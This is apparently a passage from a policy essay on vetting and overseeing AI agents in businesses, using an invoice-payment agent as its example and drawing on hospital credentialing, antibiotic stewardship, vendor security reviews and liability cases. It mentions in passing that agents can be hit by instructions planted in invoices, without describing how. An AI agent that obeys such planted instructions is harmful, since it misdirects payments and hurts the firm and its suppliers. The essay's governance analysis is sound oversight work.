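In the first row, the formulary is the better model. A hospital doesn't turn away a good surgeon just because it already has one, but a firm that adds a second invoice agent doubles its monitoring and gains little. The last row follows a suggestion by Hashimoto and colleagues that surgeons might need certification in the failure modes of each AI tool they use.

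The row on foreign invoices shows that granting separate privileges would require longer trials. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 monthly invoices come from abroad. A six-week silent trial of 3,000 invoices would include about 150 of them. If the agent made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.1 percent overall but 2 percent for foreign invoices. Lowering the foreign-invoice bound to 1 percent would take 300 foreign invoices without an error, or three months.

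In the meantime, a clerk would have to release the small foreign payments. If 60 a month are under $500, checking them takes five hours and costs $200. At an error rate of 2 percent, 1.2 of them would be wrong, for a loss of at most $600 if the firm recovered nothing. A clerk who caught half of the errors would save up to $300. But if the firm could recover three-quarters of the money, the check would save at most $75, less than it costs. So the check is worth its cost if money sent abroad is hard to get back, which it often is.

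Credentialing also fits some agents badly. Hospitals give doctors hearings partly because losing a privilege can end a career. An agent has no career to lose, so the firm should suspend it first and investigate afterwards. A doctor also remains the same person from year to year, while a new model version is more like a new applicant with the previous version's references.

The firm could keep the formulary's single list and comparison of costs, and grant separate privileges for parts of an agent's work that carry different risks. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues think hospitals could manage agents through their existing committees, including the pharmacy committee, without a separate one for AI. An ordinary firm has to create the committee anyway, so adding privileges to its forms would take little extra work.

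### Harm to people outside the firm

Both procedures mainly protect the organization and the people it serves. Antibiotic stewardship has a wider purpose, because resistance harms people the doctor will never meet.

Kim and colleagues use the late arrival of antibiotic stewardship programs as a warning about AI. Antibiotic resistance caused 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019, more than HIV or malaria. The researchers want health systems to set up oversight of algorithms before similar damage accumulates.

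Antibiotic resistance builds up and is hard to reverse, whereas a vendor can often repair a faulty model. But dependence on a few vendors could also build up, and firms that have dismissed their clerks will find it hard to go back. Stewardship programs measure total antibiotic use as well as whether each prescription was correct. A firm could likewise track what share of its payments depends on one model.

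For the invoice agent, the outsiders are mostly suppliers. A small supplier may struggle to pay its staff if an error delays a payment, yet it has no say in the firm's review. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that someone outside the team using a clinical AI system should be able to trigger a review. The firm could promise a review whenever three suppliers report the same problem within a month. It should also tell its bank and the vendor about any planted instructions it finds. These warnings help other firms more than the firm that gives them, so firms may not give them unless a contract or an industry body requires it.

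### Security reviews of vendors

Most large firms already review their software suppliers by sending a security questionnaire and asking for an independent auditor's report on matters such as encryption, staff access and the handling of breaches. The US government's FedRAMP program similarly assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. An agency can reuse the assessment behind another agency's authorization instead of repeating much of the work.

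These reviews cover things a firm can't test for itself. The invented firm can replay 20,000 invoices, but it can't see who at the vendor has access to them. However, a vendor with excellent security can still sell an agent that pays the wrong supplier, and the audit report wouldn't show it.

Hospitals separate the two questions more successfully with medical devices. Kim and colleagues describe value analysis teams that evaluate clinicians' requests and maintain device formularies, and outside purchasing groups that compare products and negotiate prices for many hospitals at once. Small firms could use a similar group to test agents.

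Ratwani, Classen and Longhurst (2024), in *The Compelling Need for Shared Responsibility of AI Oversight*, argue that the developers and users of health AI should share responsibility for testing. For the invoice agent, the vendor could sensibly test resistance to attacks, since it can repair the model, and the firm could test accuracy on its own suppliers' invoices. The security review should come first, because the firm shouldn't hand over a year of invoices for a trial if the vendor fails it.

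### Who is liable when an admitted agent causes harm

An organization that uses an agent is generally responsible for what the agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about bad advice, but a court would probably be no more lenient with a firm whose agent had sent money to the wrong account.

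David Sullivan, who leads AI work at Britain's Starling Bank, says the financial regulator will still hold banks responsible for what their AI does, but that AI companies can't walk away once they have delivered a model (quoted in 林, 2026, *駭客瞄準AI代理部署隱藏指令 自主AI信任危機浮現*). The Joint Commission similarly requires hospitals to have a governing body that assumes full legal responsibility for their overall conduct.

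If the invoice agent pays the wrong account, the firm will normally still owe the supplier. The bank will probably say it followed a valid order. The firm can try to recover the money from the vendor, but software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If those fees were $18,000, one forged invoice for $88,000 would far exceed the limit, and the vendor would point out that a clerk had released the payment.

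Penn LDI's summary of the licensing proposal suggests dividing liability differently. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under restricted licenses and for riskier functions, and liability would move to the developer as a system gained autonomy. This would give developers a reason to claim only as much autonomy as their products can handle. No such rule exists for accounting software, but a firm with enough bargaining power could ask for similar terms in its contract, with a higher limit on the vendor's liability for payments that no person released.

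Admission can create liability. Patients can sue a hospital for negligent credentialing if it let an unfit clinician practice, and *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation Requirements*, a law firm's article, calls focused review a key defense against such claims. The invented firm's records would similarly help its defense if it acted on them. A file showing that the committee knew of a 3 percent error rate and did nothing would strengthen the case against the firm.

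Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that hospitals can't make individual pharmacists responsible for AI without giving them authority over its selection, restriction and suspension. Likewise, an organization shouldn't hold a clerk responsible for an AI agent's error rate if the clerk has no power to stop the agent.

### The case for lighter vetting

Reviews take time, and the people harmed by a delay often go unnoticed. Bergman describes rural patients who wait weeks or drive for hours to see a doctor and could talk to a licensed agent instead. Gottlieb (2025), who once ran the FDA, argues more broadly in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that regulation may hold back useful tools.

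A court might one day fault an organization for waiting too long to adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that unreasonably failing to use a validated tool that had become widely accepted could be negligent, as could adopting a poorly validated one too early.

Ezekiel Emanuel, one of the authors of the *JAMA* licensing proposal, also questions the usual safeguard. According to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, he expects that as models become more accurate, a human reviewer may make their results worse. The arithmetic shows when this would happen. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is:

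*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a clerk catches half of the agent's errors and wrongly changes 0.2 percent of its correct payments.

| Agent's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70% |
| 0.4% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% |

Below about 0.4 percent, the clerk does more harm than good. The firm can measure both of the clerk's rates during the supervised pilot. It can also reduce the harm by letting clerks hold a payment but not alter it. The formula leaves out planted instructions, which a clerk might notice when an agent is performing at its worst.

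The cost of delay also depends on how good the agent is, which nobody knows before the review. The firm expects to save $8,000 a month in clerks' time. If the agent's errors cost $1,000 a month, a six-month delay wastes $42,000, far more than the cost of 100 hours of a reviewer's time. If the errors cost $10,000 a month, the same delay saves the firm $12,000. Replaying past invoices can often show within days which case applies, so the firm should do that before any slower check.

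Committees are biased toward delay because members will hear about every wrong payment by an agent they approved, but not about the savings lost while an agent awaits a decision. Employees may also respond to a refusal by using unapproved tools that nobody monitors. But the hospitals that adopted Epic's first sepsis model show the danger of approving a tool too quickly, so the speed of review should depend on what the agent can do.

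The firm could publish how long each request has waited and what the sponsor says the delay costs. Agents that only draft text could go ahead automatically if the committee hasn't answered within ten working days, but agents that release money should always wait for a decision.
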